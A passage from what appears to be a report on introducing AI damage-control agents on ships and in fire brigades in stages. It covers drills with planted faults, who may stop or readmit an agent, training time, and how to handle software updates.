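| Advising: it recommends which valves to close | 300 varied simulated breaks, some with faulty sensors, and no dangerous recommendation | It recommends a closure that would cut off a hose team | Damage control assistant |
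| Acting after approval | Officers reject at least nine of ten planted errors, and still isolate breaks faster than without the agent | An officer approves a dangerous closure | Captain |
| Acting within limits: it closes certain valves unprompted, and only ones the crew can reopen | Crews correct planted failures within the nine-minute standard, and also meet it with the agent switched off | It acts outside its limits, or a crew misses a failure in a drill | Captain, after tests by people from outside the ship |

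Anyone authorized to stop the agent can do so during a fire, but only the person in the last column can readmit it. That person should not have bought the agent or argued for it. Ashore, where command passes between officers, the fire chief would have to decide on readmission, and the dispatcher would tell each incident commander what the agent may currently do.

Several ships can share the watching stage. If they all use the same software, fifteen ships running 20 drills each would log 300 drills in a year. This stage doesn't show how people respond to the agent's output, because nobody sees it.

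The stage in which the agent acts only after an officer approves can produce worse results than the stages before and after it. The officer has an extra message to judge and still has to wait for the valve, so a poor result at this stage doesn't prove that the agent would do badly with more freedom. For water mist, which has to start within seconds, a navy might use the approval stage only in drills.

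Caution can also slow damage control. The *Shadwell*'s automatic system isolated breaks about ten times as fast as the 1998 crews had. A ship gives up that speed in every fire if its agent stays at the watching stage because nobody wants to sign off on the next one. Each stage therefore needs a review date as well as a stopping rule.

### Fear, time and software updates

Instructors can supply heat and smoke in a drill, as the Navy did on the *Shadwell*, but not the fear of dying, so a crew that calmly catches a planted fault may miss a real one. Crews may also be looking for a trick. Drills therefore provide better grounds for rejecting an agent than for approving it. If people can't notice a dead sensor in a cool room, there is no reason to expect them to notice one in a burning room, but passing only justifies a harder drill. Instructors can add a crowded radio channel, low air and a casualty,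 and can plant the agent's fault in a drill that is supposedly about something else. In a live-fire drill, a safety officer must know about the fault and be ready to reveal it.

Some of the training can be done without heat. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) asked 12 colleagues with military command experience what a simulator for such teams should include. The respondents accepted tasks that only resembled military ones, as long as teams had to work through a lot of incoming data to reach complex decisions. Their opinions don't show that the training carries over, but they are a reasonable basis for training central station staff at their desks, although the hose team still has to practise in gloves and masks.

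Training time is harder to find, but both kinds of training in the 30-team experiment fitted into the same 70 minutes as the basic course. An instructor can likewise add a failed agent to a drill the crew would run anyway. If a ship does this in one drill out of four, its crew will see five failures a year.

The objection is stronger for crews who are already behind on training. *Bonhomme Richard*'s sailors, who had failed 14 drills in a row, needed practice with hoses far more than with an agent. New York's specialist team is one answer, because only a few people have to master the machines. But everyone who acts on a drone's report still has to learn how to interpret it. A department that can't find time for that training should not use drones in its searches.

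A software update can make earlier training and testing out of date. Wu and colleagues found that leading language models miss different problems, so a crew that has learned one model's weak points may watch for the wrong mistakes after switching to another. The old test record may not apply either. If one version completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent, but if the next version has completed only 30, its bound is about 10 per cent.

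A brigade can keep the same software version for a set period and rerun the automatic tests before any change. If an update affects what the agent detects, decides or reports, the agent goes back a stage and the crew gets a short drill on the differences. A cosmetic change, such as a new menu colour, needn't trigger either step. Brown and colleagues also want systems to have rollback plans, which here would mean keeping the old version ready to reinstall.

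A brigade cannot safely refuse all updates, because some fix security holes. The contract should therefore require the manufacturer to supply security fixes separately from changes in behaviour. It should also cover agents that learn on the job, since these can change without an update. The pilot in the 30-team experiment did not learn over time, so its results don't show how to train a crew for one that does. Until there is evidence on how to do this, a brigade should switch off learning during operations and treat each batch of learned changes as a new version.
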